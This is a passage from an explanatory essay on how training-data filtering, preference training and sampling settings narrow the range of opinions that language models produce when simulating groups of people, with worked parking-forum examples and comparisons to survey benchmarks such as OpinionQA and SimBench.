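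Log-loss counts a page each time the model trains on it, so repetition changes the distribution that a perfect predictor would learn. In an extreme case, if two views had equal amounts of text left after filtering, but the model trained seven times on every page expressing the first and only once on every page expressing the second, the first view would make up 87.5% of the training text on that question. Real differences in repetition between views are presumably much smaller, since most views appear in both good and bad writing, but nobody has measured them.

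A later stage of base training can narrow the range of text further. The Olmo 3 developers trained their model on 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on another 100 billion that combined their highest-quality text with mathematics, code, question answering and instruction following. Even a base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of text that resembles a chatbot's answers.

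### From 30% of people to 6% of the text

Suppose that 30% of the people in a district want the parking money spent on village buses. They post a quarter as often as everyone else, and 30% of their posts survive the filter, against 50% of the others. For every 1,000 people, with one post from each supporter and four from each of the rest, the numbers are:

| Stage | Want village buses | Everyone else | Share wanting buses |
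|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Posts written | 300 | 2,800 | 9.7% |
| Posts that survive | 90 | 1,400 | 6.0% |

A model that predicts this corpus perfectly will give the view a 6% share. Training would penalise a model that gave it the correct 30% by about 0.18 nats per comment, roughly 13 times the penalty in the earlier example for losing nine-tenths of the calls for a car ban. The training objective therefore pushes firmly towards the wrong answer here. If the developers then repeated the other posts twice as often, the view's share would fall to 3.1%.

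Most of the loss in this example happens before any filter runs, because supporters post so little. Switching the filter off would raise their share only from 6% to 9.7%. The rates are invented, and real ones could instead make a group overrepresented. A small group of enthusiasts who post constantly in polished prose would look much larger than it is.

### When naming the group helps

The official could try to recover the missing opinions by conditioning the model, for instance by asking for replies from people who live in the villages. This can work if the posts are missing because of where people live rather than what they think.

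Suppose villagers make up 40% of the district, and three-quarters of them want the buses while nobody in the town does, which again gives 30% support overall. Whatever their opinion, villagers post a quarter as often as townspeople and lose more of their posts to the filter. Out of 1,000 people, the villagers have 120 surviving posts, 90 of which support the buses, and the townspeople have 1,200. Support for the buses therefore makes up 7% of the corpus but 75% of the villagers' posts, so a good predictor will give it a probability of 75% when the author is identified as a villager. The official can then weight the two groups by their census shares, and 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 0% gives 30%.

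Conditioning on a group fails if people keep quiet because of the opinion itself. Suppose 30% of villagers and 30% of townspeople want the buses, but supporters in both places post less and lose more posts because the idea is unpopular, so the view makes up only 6% of the text from each group. No choice of group in the prompt will raise that figure. The official could correct it by accounting for how often each side posts and how many of its posts survive, but measuring how often supporters post requires a survey of people's opinions, which would already provide the 30%.

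The method also needs text in which the model can recognise the group. Many villagers never mention where they live, and a phrase like "I live in a village" contains the kind of pronoun that lowered scores in the test of the GPT-3 filter. If townspeople wrote most of the text about villagers that is left after filtering, the prompt may produce a townsperson's idea of a villager. If the filter removed every post by a villager, the model can only use what it learned about similar people elsewhere.

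### Adding disliked text

An experiment with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, gives some evidence on whether conditioning works better when developers leave disliked text in the training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus a growing amount from 4chan, so no version lost ordinary text to make room. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points and trained each version twice.

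The researchers then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. In some runs they added a prompt asking for respectful text. In others they used steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity.

| | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
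|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without intervention, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic, as expected of a model that predicts text like its training data. But it also responded much better to instructions. On Real Toxicity Prompts, asking for respectful text nearly halved its toxicity score and barely changed the score of the model trained without 4chan text. The researchers suggest that a model trained on more toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Simple classifiers reading the models' activations did detect toxicity more accurately in the version trained with 25% 4chan text. However, toxicity under steering began to rise again once the 4chan share exceeded 10%.

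For a simulator, this suggests that leaving disliked comments in the corpus would let the official include or exclude them on request, whereas filtering them out would make that choice in advance. This evidence is indirect because the experiment used a model with about a billion parameters, measured tone rather than opinion, and tested only whether the researchers could reduce toxicity. An average toxicity score also can't show whether text that makes up a tenth of the corpus accounts for a tenth of the replies.

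## Theory: how preference training and sampling settings shrink minority responses

Leaving disliked comments in the training text helps only if the finished model can still generate them. Suppose a base model has learned to express each view on the parking charge exactly as often as the forum's members hold it. Its developers will usually train it further on human ratings, and whoever runs it will choose a sampling temperature. Both steps raise the odds between two responses to a power, and a power above 1 makes the less likely response even less likely relative to the other.

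### From raters' choices to the model's odds

The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores each response. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses while staying close to the original model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the probabilities the language model ends up with if every step succeeds completely.

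Call the two responses y and y′, let p be the share of raters who prefer y, and let r(y) and r(y′) be the reward scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, makes p depend only on the difference between the scores:

p = exp r(y) / [exp r(y) + exp r(y′)], so p / (1 − p) = exp[r(y) − r(y′)]

Developers fit the scores by minimising a log-loss, so the best-fitting scores reproduce p exactly. The best text predictor matches the frequencies in its training text for the same reason.

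In the last step, training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new model from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this step, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for y. The number β, which is above zero, sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each π(y) has to equal the same constant at the maximum:

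r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β = constant

Solving for π(y) makes it proportional to π_ref(y) × exp[r(y)/β]. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as keeping the base model and tilting it exponentially by the reward. Dividing the result for y by the result for y′ and putting in the raters' odds gives

π(y) / π(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

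If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, only the raters' odds matter:

| Raters' split | Model's split at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 / 49 | 51 / 49 | 60 / 40 | 98 / 2 |
| 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 98 / 2 | 100 / 0 (rounded) |
| 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 99.9999 / 0.0001 | 100 / 0 (rounded) |

Slocum and colleagues say that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. They also extend the result to more than two responses. If raters split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% over the four positions on parking, and the reference model gives each position a probability of 25%, then at β = 0.1 the model strongly supports the charge 99.4% of the time and strongly opposes it about once in ten billion replies. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

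These figures describe the optimum of the training objective, which a real model may never reach. They also depend on the scale of the rewards. If a reward model's scores are all ten times too large, the effect is the same as dividing β by ten.

### Raters compare texts

The share p is the fraction of raters who prefer one text to another. It matches the share who hold an opinion only if every rater votes for their own side. Suppose 20% of the base model's replies oppose the charge, which is the correct share, but the opposing replies are ruder, and 60% of raters pick the politer reply regardless of which side it takes. At β = 0.1, preference training then reduces opposition to 0.4% of replies.

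Preference training can also make a minority response more common. About three members in a hundred would make the same point as the shopkeeper who attached his delivery log. If 80% of raters prefer his comment to any other, then at β = 0.1 it makes up more than 99.99% of the replies. The training reduces the share of low-rated responses, and these include minority responses when raters mark down views they don't share or when the people who hold a view write in a way that raters dislike.

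Researchers also cannot infer raters' opinions from their choices. A 60/40 split might come from two groups with firm opposing views or from raters who are all slightly undecided. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports a proof that comparisons of two responses at a time cannot identify the different types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more.

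### Preference collapse

The other factor in the formula is the reference model, the focus of *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. It shows that a bias remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly and β is 1, because the trained model multiplies the reference model's leanings by the raters'.

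Preference training can therefore make an accurate simulator less accurate. At β = 1, a reference model with no leaning either way ends up matching the raters. A reference model that already has the correct 60/40 split ends up at 69/31, because training applies the raters' 60/40 preference on top of the split the model already has. If 1% of members support a car ban and 1% of raters prefer a response calling for one, such responses fall from 1% to about 0.01% of the model's output.

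If the reference model gives a response essentially no probability, no amount of approval from raters can make it likely. To see how often this might happen, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models very often put nearly all the probability on one response in the pair, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers the probability of a text.

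That explanation makes the finding less alarming for opinions, because many improbable texts can express the same common opinion. The experiment shows lopsided odds between individual texts, which isn't enough to conclude that the reference models had lost a point of view.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the bias remains when distance from the reference model is measured with any of a large family of alternatives called f-divergences, because the reference model's odds stay in the formula. They add that most alternatives are worse in one respect, since they fail to match the raters even when β is 1 and the reference model has no leaning.

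The alternatives can still differ a great deal in how much of the minority response they preserve. The usual penalty averages over the new model's responses, so the model is penalized little for no longer producing a response. A forward KL penalty averages over the reference model's responses and becomes infinite if one of them disappears. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that training with this penalty also concentrates on the highest-reward option once the gap in reward is large compared with β. Solving its equations for an even reference model and a 60/40 split of raters gives 89/11 at β = 0.1, compared with 98/2 under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, the minority response keeps about 1.2%, compared with practically nothing under the usual penalty.

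Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes the loss of variety. Slocum's and Xiao's groups say it does. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards less variety comes from maximising the average reward, and that the penalty opposes it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity, and that diversity keeps falling without it.

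The formula supports the second view of the cause. With no penalty, the single highest-scoring response gets all the probability, and a larger β always lowers the exponent. The complaint against the penalty is that it protects minorities badly, because raising β also ties the model more tightly to the reference model's biases. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every response the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. But a probability above zero can still be so small, such as one in ten billion, that the response would almost never appear.

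### Two remedies and what they gained

Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into its two components. One rewards the model for spreading its probability (entropy), and the other penalises responses that the reference model finds unlikely (cross-entropy). Standard training gives both the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight α, and the odds become

π(y) / π(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

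With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a 60/40 reference model and a 60/40 split of raters give 61/39, which is nearly right.

They tested the method on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one test, they drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature for all nine pairs of measures. With 128 attempts at each hard school mathematics problem, a model trained with their method solved 58% of the problems, compared with 49% for ordinary DPO and 54% for DPO at a slightly raised temperature. They also had models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. At α = 0.2, their method's responses varied about as much as those from DPO at a temperature of 1.4 and were much more coherent.

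None of these tests compared the model's split with a human one. The settings that worked well were also far from α = 1, where the method is proven to be able to represent raters proportionally. The mathematics result used α = 0.11, which turns a 60/40 split of raters into 97.6/2.4, compared with 98.3/1.7 under ordinary training. Even α = 0.2 leaves the minority with 12%. The researchers found that quality started to decline at high values of α and recommend a middle setting, so they would not normally use α = 1.

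Xiao and colleagues' remedy drops the reference model and rewards entropy alone, with a weight of exactly 1. They prove that this is essentially the only penalty that makes the model's probabilities match the reward model's preferences. In practice, the models trained this way stopped writing normal English. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the entropy reward to text that the reference model finds reasonably likely and kept the old penalty for everything else.

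This version reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, improvements of 29% and 41%. Those were the best results for each model, and the other values of β the researchers tried gave improvements of between 13% and 26%. They again measured the mismatch against the reward model and had no human distribution for comparison. The entropy of the output fell slightly when it should have risen, and the average response from Llama-2-7B grew from 108 tokens to 254. These results give little reason to think that the official's hundred replies would contain more dissent.

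### When losing variety is the aim

A defender of preference training can reply that it is supposed to make minority responses rarer. Developers want the model to write what people prefer to read, so they train it towards preferred text. If the model still gave disliked answers as often as they appear in human writing, the training would have failed.

At β = 0.1, the exponent in the formula is 10, and p to the tenth power is the chance that ten randomly chosen raters would all prefer y. The trained model therefore behaves as if someone had drawn responses from the reference model and kept only those that ten raters in a row preferred to the alternative. That filter is sensible when a resident asks how to pay the charge.

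The filter appears to help with questions that have right answers. Ordinary DPO solved 34% of easy school mathematics problems on a single attempt, while Soft Preference Learning, at the mildest setting tested, solved 24%. Slocum and colleagues also note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one of their datasets. They add that much of this disagreement is probably noise, in which case favouring the majority removes errors. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts whose answers depend on personal opinion or preference.

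Losing this variety does no harm in many uses, though the model misses some solutions to hard problems. In a simulator it defeats the purpose, because the official asked what the members would write and gets only what ten raters in a row would have approved. Developers can't choose β separately for each user, so anyone who simulates a forum with the finished model gets the β that suited a chatbot.

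### Temperature and top-p

Lowering the temperature below 1 has a similar effect and needs no training. At temperature T, a program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises the odds between any two tokens to the same power. Suppose the model must answer with a single token, A for the charge or B against it, and gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds of 9 to 1 become about 23 to 1, or about 96/4. At 0.5, they become 81 to 1, or about 99/1.

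The two exponents multiply. A 60/40 split of raters that preference training has turned into 98/2 becomes 99.7/0.3 at a temperature of 0.7. A temperature of 10 would undo a β of 0.1 in this one-token case and restore 60/40. It would be unusable for running text because it would also flatten the probabilities for every other token. Slocum and colleagues found that a DPO model was already producing strings of non-words at a temperature of 1.4.

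Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen figure, discards the rest and rescales. With a cut-off of 0.9 and a 90/10 split, A reaches the figure alone, and the program never generates B. The members' four positions show how the settings compare when a single token names the position:

| Setting | Strongly support | Mildly support | Mildly oppose | Strongly oppose |
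|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 59% | 28% | 11% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 0% |

The last row contains no strong opponents, yet its total variation distance from the members is only 0.05. Temperature and top-p can also remove a view together when neither would do so alone. With an 85/15 split, a top-p cut-off of 0.9 keeps both views, but a temperature of 0.7, applied first, changes the split to 92/8, and the cut-off then removes the minority.

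### Opinions that take many tokens

The arithmetic for temperature is exact when the survey answer is a single token, such as A or B. That doesn't hold for a written comment, because temperature acts on individual tokens and several different tokens may lead to the same opinion.

Suppose 40% of a group's members support a plan and all begin their answers with "Yes", while the 60% who oppose it split equally between "No", "Never" and "Please", at 20% each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.16 for "Yes" and 0.04 for each of the others. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, support rises to 57%. The minority view becomes the majority because its supporters happen to use the same first word. Low temperature favours the most common wording, which usually, but not always, expresses the most common view.

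A comment can also reach an opinion in stages. If a view depends on two successive two-way choices, each with a 30% chance of leading to it, the view appears in 9% of comments at temperature 1 and 2.4% at temperature 0.5. A view with the same 9% share that depended on a single two-way choice would fall to 1%. The loss therefore depends on how people phrase the view, so the official can't work it out from the temperature setting alone.

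Slocum and colleagues distinguish ordinary temperature from a version that acts on whole texts. Ordinary temperature rescales the probabilities separately at each token, which can make a text more probable than one that was previously ahead of it. Whole-text temperature raises the probability of each complete text to a power and rescales once, which preserves the order. Their training method has the same effect as whole-text temperature, with α/β as the temperature, which helps to explain why its output stays readable at high settings. But whole-text temperature still acts on texts rather than views, so if the four openings in the example were complete comments, lowering it to 0.5 would produce the same false majority.

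### Low temperature as a majority vote

People who run models lower the temperature because it often makes the answers better. The clearest demonstration is a chess experiment in *Transcendence*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024). They trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only players below a set rating. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about a 1,500 level.

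Their proof explains why temperature was essential. A model that perfectly imitates a mixture of players gets their average result, which can't exceed the best player's. At low temperature, the model instead plays the move those players would choose most often, as if they had voted. Weak players blunder in different ways, so each blunder gets few votes. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched a strong chess program's top choice from 23% to 30%.

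The vote works only if the players in the training data choose different moves, and it then removes that variety from the output. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because those players' moves were less varied.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on factual questions. They invented a world of fictional people and places and had 100 simulated experts write about it, each with only a fifth of the facts right and the rest wrong at random. A model trained on this text answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own, about a fifth. Always giving the most likely answer makes the model a far better source of facts but a very inaccurate simulation of the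 experts, because it hides that each of them was wrong about most of the facts.

The same applies to the false belief on the forum that the parking charge would pay for a new library. If a fifth of the members hold it and one token determines the answer, a temperature near zero removes it from the replies, which makes them more accurate but less faithful to the members' opinions. The same setting would also remove a correct belief held by a fifth of the members when the rest were wrong. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconception, and then a vote can't correct it. If 60% of the members believed the charge would pay for a library, every reply at that temperature would include that error.

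## Comparisons with surveys: how close simulated answers come to human ones

The theory predicts that post-trained models will give majority answers too often, and researchers can use surveys to measure the excess. Unlike the parking forum, a good survey shows what share of a named population gives each answer. Researchers ask a model the same questions and measure how far its distribution of answers is from the population's. In the largest comparison of this kind, the best model was clearly closer to the human distribution than an even split across the answers was, but its error was still more than half that of the even split. How close a model comes also depends heavily on how researchers obtain its distribution.

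### The first comparisons

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) helped start this line of work with *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early base model, short first-person life stories built from the records of real participants in American election surveys, and had it complete each story with a vote. They called the simulated participants a "silicon sample". The simulated votes closely followed the real ones.

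Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, extended the comparison to opinions in general. They built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew polls of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They gave the model each question with its answers labelled A, B, C and so on, recorded the probability it gave each letter as the next token, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared the result with the weighted share of people who chose each answer, either among all respondents or within one of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. They measured the difference with Wasserstein distance because most of Pew's answers run along a scale, and they compared refusals separately.

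"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The opinions of all 60 demographic groups in the study were closer to those of Americans as a whole than any model's were. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched Americans less closely than its base models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common views among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. A test that checked only for the most common answer would have rated it an excellent match for Democrats.

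In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a national election survey, but the simulated respondents differed less from one another than the real ones did. Minor changes to the prompt's wording changed the results, and so did running the same prompt three months later.

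### What a score of 40.8 means

These early studies each covered few models and one kind of question. *SimBench* tests 45 models on 20 datasets. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. *SimBench* has 7,167 tests on whole populations, such as American crowdworkers, and 6,343 on groups that share one trait, such as an age bracket or a religion.

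The score starts from total variation distance and compares the model with an even split across the answers:

S = 100 × [1 − (distance from model to humans) / (average distance from an even split to humans)]

The average in the denominator covers all questions in the same dataset. A perfect match scores 100, an even split scores 0 on average, and anything worse scores below 0.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 with about 34.5 each. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20 and ten scored below 0. A score of 40.8 means that the model's error was about 41% lower than the even split's, after scaling the errors within each dataset and then averaging them. Without that scaling, its average distance from the human answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the even split, or 45% lower.

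The first version of *SimBench*, from October 2025, called this "limited" ability, and the 2026 conference version calls it "meaningful but modest". Both versions also claim that the best model's predictions are closer to an even split than to the human answers. That doesn't follow from the score, which doesn't measure how far the predictions are from an even split.

The parking charge shows why. The members split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% over the four positions, a distribution 0.30 away from an even split. Suppose the average distance from an even split across the dataset is also 0.30.

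| Simulator's answers (%) | Distance from members | Distance from even split | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 / 27 / 21 / 17 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 40 |
| 68 / 30 / 2 / 0 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 40 |
| 80 / 15 / 4 / 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 / 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 83 |

The first two simulators both score 40, but the first spreads its answers too evenly, while the second gives almost no opposing answers. Only the first is closer to an even split than to the members' actual answers.

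The last simulator never produces a strong opponent and still scores 83, about twice the best model's score. The score is based on total variation distance, so it has the same weakness with rare answers. A high score on this benchmark would be good evidence that a simulator gets the common answers about right, but very weak evidence that it reproduces the rare ones.

### Size, reasoning and subject

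Larger models generally score higher. Among post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, the score rises from −12 at 3 billion parameters to 6 at 7 billion and 28 at 72 billion. Post-trained Llama 3.1 goes from about 0 at 8 billion to 17 at 70 billion and 28 at 405 billion. *SimBench* describes the trend as log-linear, meaning each doubling in size adds roughly the same number of points, so each further point requires adding more parameters than the last. However, post-trained Gemma 3 gained nothing between 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the base version of Llama 3.1 fell from 4 to 1 between 8 and 70 billion.

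Extra reasoning before the answer made almost no difference:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 |

The paper suggests that working through a question step by step produces an overly rational answer, whereas people often answer by rule of thumb. It doesn't test this explanation, and four models are a small sample.

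Knowledge appears to matter more. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with results on competition mathematics. If that pattern holds, current models should do better, since the newest ones in the benchmark, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025. But eight models are too few to separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of model size and everything else that improves with them.

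Scores also vary widely around the average from one dataset to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on OpinionQA, 48 on a survey of African countries and 20 on one of Latin American countries. All five of the leading models did worse than an even split on three datasets: a set of moral dilemmas, a set of joke ratings, and a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate other people. *SimBench* attributes this to post-training, which discourages models from voicing unattractive traits and beliefs. That is plausible for the questionnaire, where an honest answer may mean admitting to flattery and deceit, but it is a less obvious explanation for the jokes.

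### Consensus and divided questions

Post-training raises scores on questions where people mostly agree and lowers them where people are most divided. *SimBench* compared the scores of base models and their post-trained versions in 13 pairs, grouping the questions by the entropy of the human answers. Where nearly everyone gave the same answer, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. The correlation between entropy and gain across the groups was −0.94. The members' answers on the parking charge have an entropy of 0.82, so post-training would make little difference on that question on average.

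The paper also estimates that narrowing lowers the score by 1.7 points and that post-training raises it by 6.5 points in other ways, for a net gain of 4.7 points. The 6.5-point rise is probably because the model follows the instructions better and makes more use of the description of the group. These figures are rough because they rely on a statistical model that assumes nothing else explains the link between entropy and score.

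The comparison also mixes the effect of training with the effect of using a different method to get answers. For base models, the researchers used the answer probabilities. They asked post-trained models to state percentages instead, because those models' answer probabilities scored much worse, often far below zero. So the estimated loss from narrowing, 1.7 points, applies to the percentages a post-trained model states, not to the answers one would get by sampling the model a hundred times.

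Some of the base models' advantage on divided questions may come from the score itself. Suppose again that an even split is 0.30 from the human answers on average across a dataset. An even split then scores 83 on a question where people split 30/25/25/20, because it is 0.05 away, but −130 on one where they split 94/2/2/2, because it is 0.69 away. A model that gave an even split on every question would therefore appear good at simulating disagreement and bad at simulating consensus, without having learned anything about people. The trade-off is probably real, because the theory of preference training predicts it and OpinionQA showed the same sharpening, but −0.94 may overstate how strong it is.

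Training a model on people's choices in psychology experiments can also raise the score, as ordinary post-training does. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained this way, scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version. Unlike the ordinary post-trained version, Centaur did better as people disagreed more.

### Stated percentages and sampled answers

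The same model can look like a poor simulator or a fairly good one depending on how researchers obtain its distribution. Meister and colleagues compared three methods on questions from OpinionQA, a similar international dataset, and a new survey that asked 346 Americans how likely they were to read each of a set of books. They read the answer probabilities, had the model write out a string of 30 simulated answers such as "ABBBA", or asked it to state the percentages. These are the average total variation distances from the human answers:

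| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even split had a distance of 0.363. GPT-4 did much worse than an even split when judged by its answer probabilities, and was the worst of the three models. It did much better than an even split when judged by its stated percentages, and was the best of the three.

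GPT-4's answer probabilities still contained useful information. When the researchers rescaled them with a temperature, their distance from the human answers fell from 0.550 to 0.273, as expected if preference training had exaggerated the differences in probability between answers. The same correction reduced Llama 3's distance only from 0.495 to 0.469, so exaggerated differences can't be the whole explanation for that model.

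A distance of 0.23 is less impressive when compared with human guesses. Meister and colleagues asked crowdworkers to estimate how groups of Americans had answered the same questions. On OpinionQA and the book survey, the crowdworkers' average distance was 0.250, between GPT-4's 0.204 and GPT-3.5's 0.259. People are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think, as Meister and colleagues point out, and nobody would replace a survey with guesses of this quality.

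Newer models show the same gap. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared models' stated percentages with their answer probabilities on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. The human answers had an average normalised entropy of 0.77. Three open models stated percentages with entropies between 0.83 and 0.87, slightly more spread out than the human answers, but their answer probabilities were far more concentrated, with entropies between 0.17 and 0.51.

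The stated percentages and the answer probabilities often disagreed about which answer was most popular, differing on 37% of questions when the prompt asked for the views of a particular country. In those cases the stated percentages weren't right more often, although they match people better overall. The researchers gave each top answer a score of 1 if it matched the most common human answer, and a lower score the further it was from that answer on the scale. Across the three models, the average scores were 0.77 to 0.81 for the stated percentages and 0.75 to 0.81 for the answer probabilities. The stated percentages came closer to the human distributions mainly because they were spread out about as much as human answers are.

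Among six models tested on three other sets of questions, GPT-4.1 came closest to human entropy when the models stated percentages, with a gap of 0.08. When the researchers read the models' answer probabilities instead, GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, 0.67, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only 2026 model, had the smallest, 0.25. This is only weak evidence that newer models narrow the range of opinion less, because the other five models differ from one another by almost as much.

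Liu and colleagues propose blending the two distributions so that the result keeps the model's own top answer. The blend had an entropy of 0.73, very close to the human 0.75 on those questions, but its average distance from the human answers was 0.338, compared with 0.288 for the stated percentages alone. A matching entropy is therefore weak evidence that the answers themselves match. The blend is useful for describing what the model will say, but the stated percentages were a better estimate of what people think.

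Meister and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated the models because they relied on answer probabilities. That is right if the official wants to forecast a poll, but not if the official wants the hundred simulated replies, because a program draws those from the model's probabilities. Meister and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by having the model state the percentages and an ordinary random-number generator choose among the answers. The official could use this method to decide how many replies of each kind to request. It would help only if the stated percentages were right and each request produced a convincing reply.

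### Flat distributions and the order of answers

The percentages that models state tend to be too flat, and this can produce high scores for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues noticed that OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, stated percentages that matched Mongolia's survey answers better than those of any other country or region except the United States, although the prompt didn't mention a country and the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are close to evenly split, so any flat distribution will match them well.

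The score here is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

| | OLMo-3.1-32B | Even split | Share of the even split's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

Mongolia and the United States have almost the same raw score. After accounting for the even split's score, the model's answers fit Americans far better, and they fit Mongolians only somewhat better than they fit people in Myanmar, who were near the bottom of the ranking. In studies that rank groups by raw similarity, as OpinionQA did, a group can likewise rise because its members disagree with one another, even if the model has learned nothing about them.

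Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner had found a related problem in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024). They gave dozens of models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Many models favoured particular positions and labels, such as whichever answer had the letter A. After the researchers shuffled the answers to cancel this out, the models' responses were split almost evenly among the options, so the groups they seemed to represent best were those whose own answers were most evenly split.

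Suppose a model puts 50% on A, 30% on B, 15% on C and 5% on D whatever the question. If the parking survey lists strong support first and strong opposition last, the model matches the members exactly. If the survey lists the answers in reverse, the total variation distance is 0.60. Averaged over every possible order, the model gives each answer 25%. Anyone using answer probabilities therefore has to repeat each question with the answers in different orders. Santurkar and colleagues did so and report that their conclusions held. Generating free-text replies avoids the letters, but the replies are harder to count.

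### Asking for a particular group

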